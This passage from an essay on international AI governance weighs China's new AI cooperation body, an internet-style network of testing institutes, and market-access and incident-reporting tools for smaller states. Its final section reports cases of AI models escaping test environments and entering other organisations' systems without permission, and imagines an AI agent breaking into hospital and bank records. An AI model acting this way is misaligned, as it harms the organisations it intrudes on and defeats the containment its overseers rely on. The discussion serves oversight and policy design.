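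China's World AI Cooperation Organization is further along than either of the others in one respect, since governments have signed an agreement to create it. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. Countries normally have to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, so signing alone does not make the organisation operational.

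The members are states, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, and Guterres, who attended the signing, said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and had an interest in reporting the praise.

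Indonesia has a seat in the Shanghai organisation but no comparable seat in Washington or San Francisco. The seat's influence depends on the voting rules and on whether the organisation can give orders to Chinese developers. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, which suggests it will advise and train more than inspect. China could strengthen it by ordering companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to follow the organisation's standards, but Beijing would keep that power and could withdraw the order.

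A country can join more than one of these routes. Kazakhstan's president signed the Call for Control and also praised the Shanghai organisation as a potential leader in global AI. Backing several bodies is sensible for a country without a frontier developer, because it cannot know which one will matter. It is less helpful for anyone who wants common rules, because a developer facing three sets of standards can look for the easiest one.

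### Komaitis's case for a network

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes about internet governance, agrees with the Call's supporters about testing but thinks they should consider the new institution more carefully. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), he argues that too few organisations outside the companies can test a frontier model, so governments depend on the companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. A central institution would not fix this if it had to rely on the same companies.

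His alternative comes from the history of the internet, which no single organisation runs. Engineers in one body write the technical standards, while ICANN and the regional registries manage names and addresses. Computer security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the early internet, and the response was chaotic. A coordination centre followed but never became a world authority. Companies, universities and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them so they could warn each other of problems.

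For AI, the equivalent would be a network of national and regional institutes that test models and investigate incidents. They would use common methods, so that a researcher in Nairobi could repeat a test from Singapore and compare the results. Institutes accredited to handle sensitive systems safely would get controlled access to models. Komaitis expects local knowledge to matter, since a tester in Nairobi may notice a problem with language or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

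A network of institutes has advantages over waiting for a treaty. Several institutes already exist, no state can veto the whole network, and a country can join by building an institute that serves its own needs. If one institute comes under political pressure, the others can continue. The network would also answer part of the American objection, because nobody in it would have authority over the United States.

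Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and the best reply starts from that concession. After the Morris worm, a university that wanted to investigate could examine its own computers, but an institute in Nairobi that wants to examine Claude before its release has to ask Anthropic, because the model is on computers that Anthropic controls. Connecting a hundred institutes in a network would not give them the access they lack, because they would all still have to ask the same few companies. A government, a group of governments or an international institution has to require the companies to grant access.

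A network also has trouble making decisions. Suppose testers in London think a new model is safe enough, testers in Nairobi think it is not, and the developer plans to release it on Monday. Sharing their methods may help the testers understand why they disagree, but in a pure network the developer still decides whether to release the model. This is acceptable when the risk is a badly translated health leaflet, but much less so when the model could help someone make a virus.

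Distribution can also reproduce existing inequality. High-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. Internet security has been organized as a network for more than 35 years without closing that gap.

Komaitis's network would work best for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Many of the leading ones are Chinese. An institute in Nairobi can test open-weight models without permission, remove their safeguards to see how they behave, and publish the results. Testing closed models would require both the network and the institution, since the institutes would supply the knowledge and the institution would obtain the access. The signatories of the Call for Control asked for both, so the disagreement is largely about which to build first.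 Starting with the institutes seems wiser, because an institution without skilled testers would have to rely on what the companies told it.

### What could the signatories do without Washington and Beijing?

The 32 states that had signed the Call by late November could create an institution among themselves. That institution could not inspect a data centre in Texas or order an American company to stop training a model. But its members control their own markets, employ their own scientists and can observe what happens on their own territory.

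**Market access.** In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to sell in a market. The signatories of the Call for Control could adopt a similar rule and require an accredited test before a company sells a new model in any of their countries. Kenya would gain the most from acting jointly. A developer that earns $20 million a year in Kenya might leave rather than accept a test that costs $30 million. It would probably take the test if all the members required it and together accounted for a fifth of its $50 billion in annual sales. Leaving would then cost it $10 billion a year, while a one-month delay to a new model would put at most about $830 million of sales at risk.

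The developer could also release the model in the United States first. American banks would then have it a month before German banks, which would ask their government for an exemption. If Germany gave in, the developer would have less reason to wait for Kenya. The rule would be more stable if members agreed in advance that no country could make exceptions alone and set a short deadline for the testers. The US government might also treat the rule as a trade barrier and retaliate.

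Even a united market has no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally or that the US government uses for intelligence work. It also cannot easily keep out an open-weight model.

The members could start testing immediately, because any institute can buy an ordinary account and ask a chatbot for medical advice in Swahili, Turkish and Icelandic. These tests would catch many of the faults that the UN panel's brief describes. Small countries could divide the work by each testing its own languages and sharing the results.

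Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute obtained access to Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, which suggests that companies will work with foreign testers they trust. A joint institute could offer a company one test that 32 countries would accept, instead of 32 separate tests. This would save the company money, giving it some reason to agree voluntarily. The developer would still choose how much to reveal, and export controls could stop it from revealing anything about its most capable models.

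**Incident reports.** Host countries need no one's permission to report what AI systems do to people and computers on their territory. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records in Oslo and a bank's in Nairobi in the same week. Each victim may assume the intruder was an ordinary hacker. With a shared register, the members could notice that both attacks followed the same unusual pattern and ask the likely developer for an explanation.

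The victims would not see every incident, however. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Outsiders learned the details because the companies published them. A near miss that stays inside the laboratory has no victim to report it, so the members would have to require companies to report such incidents as a condition of sale.
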